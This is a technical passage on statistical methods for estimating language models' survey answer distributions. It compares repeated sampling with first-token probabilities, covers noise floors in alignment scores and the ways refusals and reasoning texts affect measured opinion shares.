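Robinson gave two open models 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey and had them generate respondents either one or ten per completion. For Qwen3.8-27B, generating ten per completion slightly reduced the error in the distributions of single questions, from 0.127 to 0.115 of each question's range, but increased the error in the correlations between questions by 48 to 58 percent. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the correlation error rose by 114 to 127 percent. Most of the increase in correlation error came from exaggerated relationships between questions.

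A further experiment shows that earlier answers in a list influence later ones. Robinson gave the model nine completed respondents, each with a body mass index and a daily number of sedentary minutes, and had it generate a tenth. When he paired high values with high ones, the two measures correlated at 0.96 across the tenth respondents Qwen generated. When he paired the same high values with low ones, the correlation was −0.67. So a list can bring the answer shares for single questions closer to the human ones and still be a poor estimate of how the model would answer if it generated each respondent separately.

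A researcher who uses lists of answers anyway should treat each completion, not each answer, as the independent unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a clustered standard error for test questions that come in related groups, and the same formula works when each completion is treated as a group of answers.

### Sampling error

For independent completions, the standard error of an option's share, its typical distance from the true probability, is

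$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}_k) = \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

Option B in the four-option example has a probability of 0.80, so the standard error of its estimated share is about 0.09 with 20 completions and 0.04 with 100. An approximate 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so 20 completions would usually put B's share between 0.62 and 0.98. Halving the standard error takes four times as many completions.

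Repeated sampling can miss rare options entirely. The chance that an option of probability $p$ never appears in $n$ completions is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 0.37 with 100 completions, and it takes about 300 completions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the option at least once. When an option never appears, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. It is better to report a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the option's probability, which is about $3/n$, or 3 percent after 100 completions.

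A sharply peaked model needs fewer draws because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A standard error of 0.04 requires 156 completions for an option with probability 0.5, 100 for one with 0.8, and only 6 or 7 for one with 0.99. Twenty completions from a model as peaked as text-davinci-003 would usually all be the same, which is enough to show that the other options have little probability but not how their probabilities differ. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of that value takes about 9,900 completions.

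Researchers also set the number of draws by experiment. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked each model one question 300 times, compared repeated samples from those answers, and looked for the sample size at which a statistical test no longer found a difference between them. The average was 190, which the study then used for every prompt. This method tends to give a somewhat low number, because two samples of 190 from the same 300 answers share many of them and so look more alike than fresh samples would. However, the researchers expected the question to produce unusually varied answers, which makes the estimate more cautious for other prompts.

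The formula assumes that all $n$ completions come from one distribution, but a company can change the model behind an interface during a long run, and even a fixed model can give slightly different probabilities under different software. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compared implementations of attention, a central calculation in most language models. For one pair, the measured distance fell to the noise level with more repetition because both settings ran the same code. For another pair, it levelled off at a positive value.

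Repeating the whole run on another day is a simple way to check for changes besides the random draw. If two runs differ by more than you would expect from their standard errors, something else has changed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used two runs with different seeds to gauge the variation between runs. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared each model's repeated runs on a survey and concluded that random variation couldn't explain the gap between the models and the human respondents.

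### Noise lowers alignment scores

An option's share is too high as often as it is too low, so the error averages out over many questions. A distance score has no such protection. OpinionQA's score uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as a sum of gaps between cumulative shares. For $K$ ordered options,

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

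where $F_P(k)$ is the total share of the first $k$ options under $P$. Because of the absolute values, a random gap in either direction adds to the distance.

Suppose a model's true distribution is exactly the human one in the four-option example, (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10). Its true distance is 0 and its true score is 1. With $n$ completions, each cumulative share misses its true value $F$ by an average of about

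$$\mathbb{E}\left|\hat{F} - F\right| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2F(1-F)}{\pi n}}$$

The cumulative shares are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. For $n = 20$, the average errors in these shares are about 0.082, 0.082 and 0.054, which add up to 0.217. Dividing by the three steps on the scale gives an average loss of 0.072, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.071.

| Completions | Standard error for $p = 0.8$ | Chance of missing an option with $p = 0.01$ | Average score of a perfect match |
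|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 82% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 37% | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.7% | 0.99 |

The loss is much smaller for a model that is far from the human distribution. The peaked model in the example, with (0.05, 0.80, 0.13, 0.02), has a true score of 0.84. Its first cumulative share is 0.05, against 0.30 for people, and an estimate from 20 completions will hardly ever exceed 0.30. Random errors therefore widen the gap about as often as they narrow it, and the average score falls by only about 0.001. Because small samples lower the scores of the best models most, the true difference of 0.16 between the perfect model and the peaked one would appear as 0.09 with 20 completions each.

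A similar problem arises if a study uses token probabilities for one model and 10 completions for another. Even if both models matched people perfectly, only the second model's score would drop, by about 0.10.

Averaging over more questions doesn't cancel the effect of the noise, because noise never raises the expected score on any question. Standard advice on repeated sampling can therefore mislead here. Miller considers average marks on tests with right and wrong answers, where the noise does cancel. In one of his examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance of the average, and even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds. Four answers per question would be far too few for a distance score.

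The most reliable correction is to draw more completions. If that isn't possible, a researcher can measure the noise floor, which is the distance that even a perfect simulator would show. One way is to draw $n$ artificial answers from the human distribution, score them, and repeat this a few thousand times. In the example with 20 draws, the scores would average 0.93, so a model that scores 0.92 is close to what a perfect simulator would score on average.

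Human samples are noisy too, particularly for small subgroups. In the four-option example, comparing 100 completions with 50 respondents would give an average loss of about 0.06 even if both came from the same distribution, against 0.03 if the human shares were known exactly. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) therefore measures each group against its own noise floor. It computes one floor with a formula and checks it by comparing random halves of the respondents. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also compares halves of its human data. On a scale of belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart, while the answers from various model configurations were on average 0.19 from the human answers, far more than noise could explain.

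Subtracting the floor from the measured distance works when the model matches the target, but it overcorrects when the model is far off, because noise then adds little to the distance. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) pools the model's values with the target values, splits the pool at random 999 times, and subtracts the average distance between the two parts. Taking 0.07 off the peaked model's distance would raise its score from 0.84 to 0.91, although noise had barely lowered that score. Reporting the floor next to the score is safer.

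A bootstrap interval shows how much the score would vary from one sample to the next. The researcher draws $n$ answers with replacement from the $n$ observed ones, recomputes the score, repeats this many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows for it with more complicated estimators, which would include a distance. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias, since each resample adds its own noise. It also can't produce an option that was absent from the original completions, and if they all contained the same answer, the interval has zero width.

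*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports no uncertainty interval for the model's answers and treats the counts from 100 queries as fixed. This has little effect in its example, where the model chose 5 on a ten-point scale in 90 percent of its replies, a share with a standard error of 0.03, and its scaled distance from the human answers was 0.365. The omission would matter for a model whose answers varied as much as people's and whose distance from the human answers was about the size of the sampling noise.

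### Cost

Sampling takes more computation than the single run behind a token-probability estimate, and far more if each reply is a paragraph. Software for open models can reduce the difference by processing the prompt once and generating many replies from it, but the extra computation still adds up in a large study. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 2,420 population groups from 59 countries on 160 questions. That is 387,200 prompts for each model and setting, and sampling each prompt 100 times would take nearly 39 million completions.

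They used token probabilities instead, after checking them against 100 completions per prompt for four open models. The prompts asked for a single letter and included three worked examples of the format. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ and ignores the order of the options. The median similarity was 0.996 and the mean was 0.980. With four options and 100 completions, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.005, so on a typical question the two estimates agreed about as closely as sampling noise allows. The lower mean suggests that the estimates really differed on some questions.

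Sampling may require many more draws when a question has many options. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) quotes a general bound on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares and the true probabilities. With $b$ options and $n$ draws, this distance is on average at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{b/n}$. Keeping the bound at 0.05 takes 400 draws for four options and 30,000 for 300.

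*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, the 2026 study of travel destinations, had 300 airports as options. It rejected repeated sampling partly because reliable estimates for the less popular airports would take thousands of requests per distribution, and partly because the answers in its pilot varied so little. In 300 requests for a destination from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B chose Chicago O'Hare 97 percent of the time and Chicago Midway the other 3 percent, even at temperature 1. When the model wrote out percentages at the same temperature, they covered 34 airports. The study concluded that single choices fail to capture the structure of the distribution, and used verbalized distributions instead.

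The pilot can also be taken as a successful measurement of a very peaked distribution. The standard error on O'Hare's share is 0.01, and any airport that never appeared in the 300 answers probably has a probability below 0.01. The verbalized percentages differ so much because they measure something else. Repeated sampling would need many more runs only if the researchers wanted the probabilities of the 298 airports that never came up. For that purpose, scoring every airport code with token probabilities would be more efficient, since it takes 300 to 900 runs and gives a value for even the least likely airport.

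## When the first token and the written answer disagree

Repeated sampling counts the answers in whole replies, while the token-probability estimate usually depends only on the first token. If a model opens with "Sure!" or "I don't have personal opinions", its answer comes later or not at all, so the two estimates can differ no matter how many replies the researcher samples.

### Adding up the openings

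Call the first token of a reply its opening. The probability that the written answer is option $i$ is a sum over all possible openings $o$:

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, P(i \mid o)$$

Here $P(o)$ is the probability that the model opens with $o$, and $P(i \mid o)$ is the probability that a reply with this opening chooses option $i$. The first-token reading keeps only the openings that are option letters, counts each letter as a choice of that option, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

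Suppose a model answering a two-option question opens with "A" with probability 0.24 and with "B" with probability 0.06. The other 0.70 goes to openings such as "Sure" and "I". After those openings, the reply chooses A 10 percent of the time, chooses B 60 percent and refuses 30 percent.

| Opening | Probability | Reply chooses A | Reply chooses B | Reply refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
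| "B" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

A is the top answer in the first-token estimate, with 0.24 out of 0.30, or 80 percent. In the written answers, with refusals dropped, B is the top answer with 61 percent, and A has 0.31 out of 0.79, or 39 percent.

The size of the gap depends on two quantities. Let $q$ be the first-token estimate, $r$ the distribution of the answers that follow other openings, and $w$ the share of all answers that follow those openings, again without refusals. The written answers are then a mixture of $q$ and $r$, and their total variation distance from the first-token estimate is

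$$\text{TV}(\text{written}, q) = w \cdot \text{TV}(r, q)$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.49 out of 0.79, or 0.62. A gets 14 percent of the answers that follow other openings, compared with 80 percent in the first-token estimate, so the second factor is 0.66 and the gap is 0.41. The gap would be small if few answers followed other openings, or if those answers were split among the options in the same proportions as the first-token estimate. Since $w$ can't exceed the probability outside the option letters, a valid mass of 0.98 limits the gap to 0.02, provided that replies which open with a letter also give that letter as their final answer.

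Instruction-tuned models can put nearly all their probability on one first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When a token that dominant is an option letter, the estimates from token probabilities and from repeated sampling nearly agree, but they may be far apart when it is "Sure", because the option letters then share at most 0.5% of the probability.

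### Mismatches in six models

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first token and the written answer indicate different options. They tested six instruction-tuned models: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and Mistral's Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2 and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They used 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues and left out those about the respondent's personal circumstances.

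Each model received every question ten times, with the options in a new random order each time, and replied using greedy decoding. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest log-probability. The candidates included the letter for "Refused", which OpinionQA's own method excludes.

The instructions came in four versions. The loosest told the model to select one of the listed options. The second added that it should give only a single letter, and the third added that it should start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed the format with a dummy question whose options were "Option 1" to "Option 3" and whose answer was "C".

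Finding the choice in the written replies took more work. Searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop labelled 55 percent of them correctly, and only 25 percent of those from Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand, 414 from each of five models, and fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B on four fifths of them. It classified the rest with an average accuracy of 99 percent. The sixth model, Mistral 7B v0.1, followed the format closely enough for simple rules to work. All the hand-labelled replies came from the version of the prompt that asked for only one letter, so the classifier may be less accurate on the looser version. Errors of a few percentage points would be far too small to explain the largest mismatches.

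In the Llama 2 family, the first token and the written answer disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for the 7B model and 13.3 percent for the 70B model. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. In five of the six models, the disagreement rate fell as the instruction became stricter, but some disagreement remained even when the prompt told the model to start with a letter.

Under greedy decoding, the model begins its answer with the most probable token. If that token is an option letter, the first-token answer and the written answer normally agree. A mismatch therefore usually means that some other first token was more probable than every option letter. For Llama 2 7B, the two answers differed in about two thirds of cases, and this must have been true of most of them.

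The dummy question produced more mismatches than the start-with-a-letter instruction in five of the six models. With the dummy question, Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85 percent of the time, against 32 percent with the instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The options were in random order, so their content can't explain the preference for C. When Wang and colleagues changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token and written answers moved towards A and B, so an example meant to teach the format can also bias the model towards a particular letter.

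A high mismatch rate is good evidence that the first token predicts the written answer poorly, but it doesn't measure the error in the estimated opinion shares. In the two-option example, if the whole 0.70 of probability is on "Sure", greedy decoding begins with "Sure" and will probably end in B, which counts as a mismatch. If many tokens share the 0.70 and none has more than 0.24, greedy decoding begins with "A" and there is no mismatch. The opinion distributions differ by 0.41 in both cases.

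### Refusals

Wang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the model chose the listed option "Refused" or declined in words. Llama 2 7B refused in up to 51.4 percent of cases, and the 70B model in less than 10 percent. Refusals caused a large part of the mismatches, but many had other causes, such as a conversational opening followed by a different option.

Santurkar and colleagues had found few refusals in OpinionQA. They tested different models, but their method would also have missed many refusals written in words, because it measures refusal only by the probability of the letter for "Refused". A model that declines in words typically starts with "I", and its refusal then affects neither the opinion distribution nor the refusal rate.

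*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) recovered such refusals from the probability of the reply's opening, using questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I", and most of Qwen3-8B's with "I" or "As", while almost no other replies began that way. *SDialog* (2025) reports an average probability of 0.95 for "I" when Llama 3 8B Instruct received harmful requests. This method is much less reliable for opinion questions, because "I would choose B" has the same first token as "I cannot answer that".

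The format of a question can also affect whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tracked both models' provisional next-token predictions from layer to layer. With lettered options, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the middle layers, whether or not the model tended to refuse the open-ended version. With open-ended questions, the tendency to refuse built up gradually. So a prompt that forces a letter may remove refusals that users would meet in ordinary conversation, and the two estimates could agree perfectly while both miss those refusals.

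Models may also refuse some questions more often than others. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict the favourability ratings of candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict Kamala Harris's ratings but not Donald Trump's. Dropping the refusals and averaging the rest would leave results for only one candidate, and this model would then be compared with others on a different set of questions.

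### Which reading is more stable

*My Answer is C* also measured the entropy of the answers across the ten option orders. This entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option, whatever its position. The last two columns of the table give this entropy on OpinionQA under the loosest instruction. The other columns come from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with the instruction to give only a single letter.

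| Model | MMLU mismatch | MMLU accuracy, first token | MMLU accuracy, text | OpinionQA entropy, first token | OpinionQA entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 1.14 | 0.43 |
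| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The written answers were more stable in every model except Mixtral. They were more accurate in all six models, and the accuracy gap was largest in the two with the most mismatches. Exam questions have correct answers, so this gap is evidence that the written answer reflects a model's knowledge better than the first token does.

The entropy figures partly reflect refusals, however. A model that refuses in all ten orders is perfectly consistent, and Llama 2 7B refused often.

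Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, studied stability in more detail, using MMLU with Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B v0.2. They introduced typos, swapped letters or words, reordered the options, and added options such as "I do not know". They compared the written answers with the first-token answers before and after correction with PriDe, a method that estimates and removes a model's preference for particular option letters.

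First-token and written answers were about equally stable in Mistral 7B, where they disagreed on only 10.2 percent of questions. In Gemma 7B they disagreed on 56.8 percent, and the first-token answers varied more than the written ones when the options were reordered (entropy of 0.87 versus 0.56). Adding three options changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70 percent of questions in the Gemma and Llama 2 models, much more often than it changed the written answer. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers showed less bias toward particular option letters than even the corrected first-token answers.

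The sum over openings suggests a reason. When the option letters have little total probability, their renormalised shares are ratios of very small numbers. A typo may change those numbers by a large proportion without affecting what the model is likely to write.

Some of the instability came from reading the probabilities at the wrong token. Llama 2 always began its response with a space, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Wang and colleagues therefore tried the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The resulting answers were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

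*Look at the Text* covers only four models, a small sample for establishing that instability rises with the mismatch rate. Refusals again make the written answers look better in places. For example, Llama 2 7B showed no letter bias on moral scenarios because it refused all 895 questions in that category. Both papers also used greedy decoding, so they show that a single written choice is more stable, but not that repeated sampling gives a more stable distribution.

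The models in both papers date from 2023 and early 2024, and evidence from newer models is less direct. Ahnert and colleagues tested Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 on political survey questions in four formats, with the options given as letters or in full, and in the original or reversed order. They did not report how often the first token and the text disagreed, but they measured agreement between formats with Fleiss's kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

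For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, Ahnert and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 with free replies that the same model then classified. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, kappa was 0.23 and 0.54. These results support *Look at the Text* on actual survey questions. In the smallest models, however, kappa was higher with first-token probabilities (0.34) than with free replies (0.20). Restricting the vocabulary to the response options raised the first-token kappa in the largest models from 0.27 to 0.53, so part of the instability probably came from options missing from the list of returned tokens. Token-based methods also produced more invalid answers, especially in reasoning models, even though Ahnert and colleagues read those models' probabilities after the reasoning had ended.

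### Close agreement when the prompt forces a letter

Jian and colleagues, by contrast, compared token probabilities with repeated sampling and found a median similarity (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) of 0.996 and a mean of 0.980. The comparison covered four models, GLM-4-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, whose individual means ranged from 0.960 to 0.992.

The prompts made the model unlikely to begin its answer with anything but a letter. Each prompt described the person to simulate and then showed three finished exchanges in which a user asked what 1+1 is and listed three options, and the assistant replied with one letter. The survey question followed in the same format. The correct letters in the exchanges were B, C and A, which avoided the bias towards one letter that *My Answer is C* found with its single dummy question.

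The two sets of results are compatible because the weight $w$ differs between them. After three one-letter replies, the obvious continuation is a fourth, so nearly all the probability should be on option letters, and the written answer is the first token. *My Answer is C* gave its models no such exchanges, and they often began their answers with a sentence.

Describing a person in the prompt may also have reduced refusals. In many of the refusals in *My Answer is C*, the model said it had no personal opinions, which makes less sense as an objection when it is answering as a young Ethiopian with a high income. The models differed too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

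Sampling noise explains some of the remaining gap. For $K$ options and $n$ completions, the expected divergence between a distribution and a sample from it, with logarithms to base 2, is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{JSD}] \approx \frac{K-1}{8n \ln 2}$$

The 160 questions have 4.8 options on average, so sampling noise from 100 completions would produce a mean divergence of about 0.007 if every option had an appreciable probability. The noise is lower when most of the probability is on one option, so it accounts for at most about a third of the mean gap of 0.020. It could explain nearly all of the 0.008 mean gap in the best model, but only about a sixth of the 0.040 mean gap in the worst.

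The remaining difference could be small on every question or large on a few, and the high median suggests the latter. In the two-option example, the first-token estimate and the written answers have different favourites, but the divergence between them is 0.13, a similarity of 0.87. If one question in ten had a gap that large and the rest had only noise, the mean similarity would be about 0.98. The mean can therefore be high even when the two estimates disagree badly on a fair number of questions.

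The two estimates also agree more easily when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five simulated respondents, 50 times for each pair of question and respondent. In 57 percent of the pairs, all 50 answers were the same. When nearly all the first-token probability is on one letter and the model then writes that letter, the two estimates match with hardly any sampling noise. High average agreement over many such questions gives little information about agreement on questions where the model's answers are divided.

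Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options. They do not claim that first-token probabilities can replace open-ended generation for other expressions of values, complex reasoning or real-world behaviour. The comparison covered only four of the nine models in their main analysis. One of the five models it left out was Llama-2-7B, whose chat version had the highest mismatch rate in *My Answer is C*. The comparison used the basic English prompts, so it doesn't directly support the results for other languages or for models that received further training.

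### Checking a new set-up

Whether first-token probabilities match the written answers depends on the combination of model and prompt, so a researcher who wants to use the probabilities should test them with the same model and prompt the study will use. The test needs full replies to only some of the questions.

1. Record the valid mass of every question. Where it is above 0.98, the gap can't exceed 0.02 as long as replies keep to their opening letter.
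2. Choose about 30 questions at random, and add those with the lowest valid mass. If one question in ten has a serious gap, 30 random questions have a 96 percent chance of including at least one.
3. Draw 100 completions for each chosen question, with the identical prompt, temperature 1 and no truncation. Let the replies run to their end. Stopping after one token would only sample the first-token distribution again.
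4. Classify the written answers, check some of the labels by hand, and count refusals separately.
5. Compare the distance between the two estimates with what chance would produce. For the token probabilities in the four-option example, 100 completions would give an average total variation distance of about 0.04 from noise alone.

*QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, can automate much of this work. It supports both token probabilities and open-ended replies that a model then classifies.

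The random questions provide an estimate of the typical gap. The questions with low valid mass show how bad the worst cases are, but including them in the average would overstate the typical gap. Evaluations of current models may need both figures, since Gemma 4 12B's valid mass in Mohammadi's test was close to 1 on the typical question but about 0.05 on the worst.

Tabulating the opening of each reply against its final answer also helps, because the table supplies the terms of the sum over openings. It may show replies that begin with one letter and choose another option, or that choose two. One reply in *My Answer is C* began with option C and then offered D as equally likely. More often the table will show which other tokens received the missing probability. If most of it is on a space or on "Answer:", the researcher can read the probabilities at a later position. If it is on "Sure", stricter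 instructions or several varied examples may move it to the letters. Another remedy is to add a fixed opening, as Ahnert and colleagues did and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes. Every remedy except reading at a later position changes the prompt, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison. If the study is about what the model writes under the original prompt, the researcher should keep that prompt and count the written answers.

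## Answers that come after reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, it may not name an option until hundreds of tokens into its reply. A researcher can read the probabilities at the point where the answer appears, but they depend on the reasoning before it. That reasoning is sampled at random, so another completion of the same prompt would contain different reasoning and could have very different answer probabilities.

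### One distribution per text

Treating a model's probability of "yes" as a share of answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, works when "yes" or "no" comes straight after a fixed prompt. When the model first writes a reasoning text $r$, the share of completions that choose option $k$ is an average over all the texts it could write:

$$P(k) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(k \mid r)$$

The formula has the same form as the sum over openings. Researchers can tabulate the few common openings, but a long reasoning text hardly ever occurs twice, so in practice they have to estimate the average from a sample of texts.

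Suppose that 70 percent of a model's reasoning texts on a two-option question argue for B, and that after each of these the model gives B a probability of 0.99 and A a probability of 0.01. The other 30 percent argue for A, and the two probabilities are reversed. B's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, and A's is 0.304. After any single text, though, B's probability is either 0.99 or 0.01, which is far from the overall 0.696. Greedy decoding makes this error harder to notice because it normally produces the same reasoning, and therefore the same probabilities, every time.

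With random sampling, a single reading is right on average, since many such readings would average 0.696, but it makes the answers look too concentrated. The entropy of an average of several distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies, and here the normalised entropy is 0.08 after each text and 0.89 for the model's actual answers. A study that takes one reading per question could report that reasoning had made the model almost certain, even though its answers split 70 to 30.

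Using a single reading per question also lowers alignment scores. If 69.6 percent of people chose B, this model would match them exactly and should score 1. But scoring many such questions from one reading each would give an average of only 0.59.

The letters also have probabilities at the start of the reply, before any reasoning. These describe how the model would answer without reasoning, which may differ from how it answers after reasoning.

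### Averaging the readings

A combined estimator uses both sampling and token probabilities. The researcher samples $m$ reasoning texts, reads the probability of each option at the answer's position after each text, and averages:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(k \mid r_j)$$

The alternative is to let the model finish each completion and count one answer per text. Both methods have the expected value $P(k)$, but counting adds the randomness of the final draw. Write $q$ for $P(k \mid r)$, which varies from text to text, and $p$ for its average. The variance of a single counted answer then has two parts:

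$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The variance from counting answers comes partly from differences between reasoning texts and partly from the random draw of an answer after each text. Averaging the answer probabilities removes the second part, which can't be negative, so the combined estimator never has a higher variance than counting. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random outcome with its expected value given what is already known, here the reasoning text.

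How much it helps depends on how strongly each text determines the answer. The table compares the 70–30 example with an invented model whose reasoning leaves the answer less certain.

| | B's probability after 70% of texts | B's probability after 30% of texts | Variance of one counted answer | Variance of one reading | Counted answers as precise as 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning settles the answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.212 | 0.202 | 105 |
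| Reasoning leaves it open | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.218 | 0.034 | 648 |

In the first row, nearly all the variation is between texts, so only more texts can reduce the error. With 20 texts, the standard error of B's share is still 0.10. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, readings would have zero variance and a single reading would give the exact distribution, as it does for a model that answers immediately.

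Drawing ten answers after each of ten texts gives a standard error of 0.14 in the first row, hardly better than drawing one answer per text. If the 100 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.05.

The order of averaging and renormalising also matters when some probability falls outside the options. Suppose that after half the reasoning texts the model puts all its probability on B, and after the other half it puts 0.2 on A and 0.8 on a refusal. Renormalising after each text and then averaging gives A and B 50 percent each, but B makes up 83 percent of the completions that choose an option. Averaging the raw probabilities first and renormalising once at the end gives the 83 percent figure.

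### Does one text settle the answer?

Some published methods produce reasoning that favours a single option by design. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a model received an OpinionQA question, a demographic group and the group's most popular answer, and had to explain why that answer was the most popular, reaching the conclusion only at the end. This reasoning argues for one option even if the group is almost evenly divided, so a model that answers from it will probably put most of its probability on that option.

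Researchers can also prompt a model to reason about several views before it answers. A baseline in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) prompts the model to analyze step by step how different demographic groups in a country see the question, then prompts it again for an answer distribution based on that analysis. This distribution could give more than one option a substantial share. It still depends on the particular analysis, and repeating both steps would show how much it varies.

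Reasoning texts sometimes vary little from one sample to the next. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models write five separate claims about a survey question for each trait of a simulated person. The claims differed on all the religion questions, but on only 60 percent of the gender questions and 15 percent of the politics questions. On whether a government should be allowed to keep public areas under video surveillance, the claims were always in favour, whatever the person's traits. Sampling more texts would not widen the distribution on such a question, because the model's own opinion distribution is narrow.

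### Evidence on narrowing

Testing whether reasoning itself narrows the range of answers requires asking the same model the same questions with and without reasoning, sampling each prompt many times, and comparing the spread. Each available study does part of this.

Yu and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They simulated 100 respondents on 16 World Values Survey questions with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The answers after reasoning were heavily concentrated on a few options, most of all in Llama 4, but their accuracy and diversity did not differ significantly from those of direct answers. Reasoning brought the answers closer to the human distribution in five of nine combinations of model and topic, and the average change in Wasserstein distance was only 0.02.

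One of their cases shows how reasoning can lead a model away from a respondent's view. A man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. The model simulating him reasoned that he valued education equally for both, regardless of past norms, and answered "strongly disagree".

The experiment measured how answers vary between simulated people, not how they vary when one prompt is repeated. It also included no reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek R1, so its finding of little difference may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

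In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 20 times per group as a randomly chosen member of that group, and wrote a one-sentence justification before each score.

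The model's answers had a standard deviation 0.423 lower, on average, than the human answers. Gong, Sanders and Schneier attribute this mainly to the many sets of 20 in which every answer was the same. An option with a probability of 0.86 would be chosen all 20 times in only about 5 percent of sets, so most of these identical sets probably came from distributions even more concentrated on one option. Taking only 20 answers lowers a standard deviation by a few percent on average, far too little to explain the gap.

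The figure of 0.423 must be in points on the original response scales, which had two, four or five options, and not a fraction of the response range. The study rescales the means to run from 0 to 1 but describes no such rescaling for the standard deviations. The largest difference in standard deviation it reports is 0.591, which would be impossible on a 0-to-1 scale, where no standard deviation can exceed 0.5. A group split evenly on a two-option question has a standard deviation of 0.5, so losing 0.423 would remove most of the spread. On a five-point scale, where the standard deviation can reach 2, the same loss could be fairly modest. Because 0.423 is an average over all the questions, it doesn't show which of these cases is typical.

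It also does not show that the justification caused the narrowing, because the model always wrote a justification before giving a single answer. GPT-4o-mini's answers might have been just as uniform without one, since Nguyen and colleagues found many models whose probabilities for "yes" were close to 0 or 1 without any reasoning.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested how asking for a justification affects verbalized distributions by requesting percentages with and without one. The standard deviation of these distributions was about 0.046 points higher on average than that of the human answers, and asking for a justification lowered it by 0.013. This is direct evidence that justifications narrow verbalized distributions, though the effect is small and made the percentages slightly more accurate. The result is about the spread a model describes, which can differ greatly from the spread of its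 own answers.

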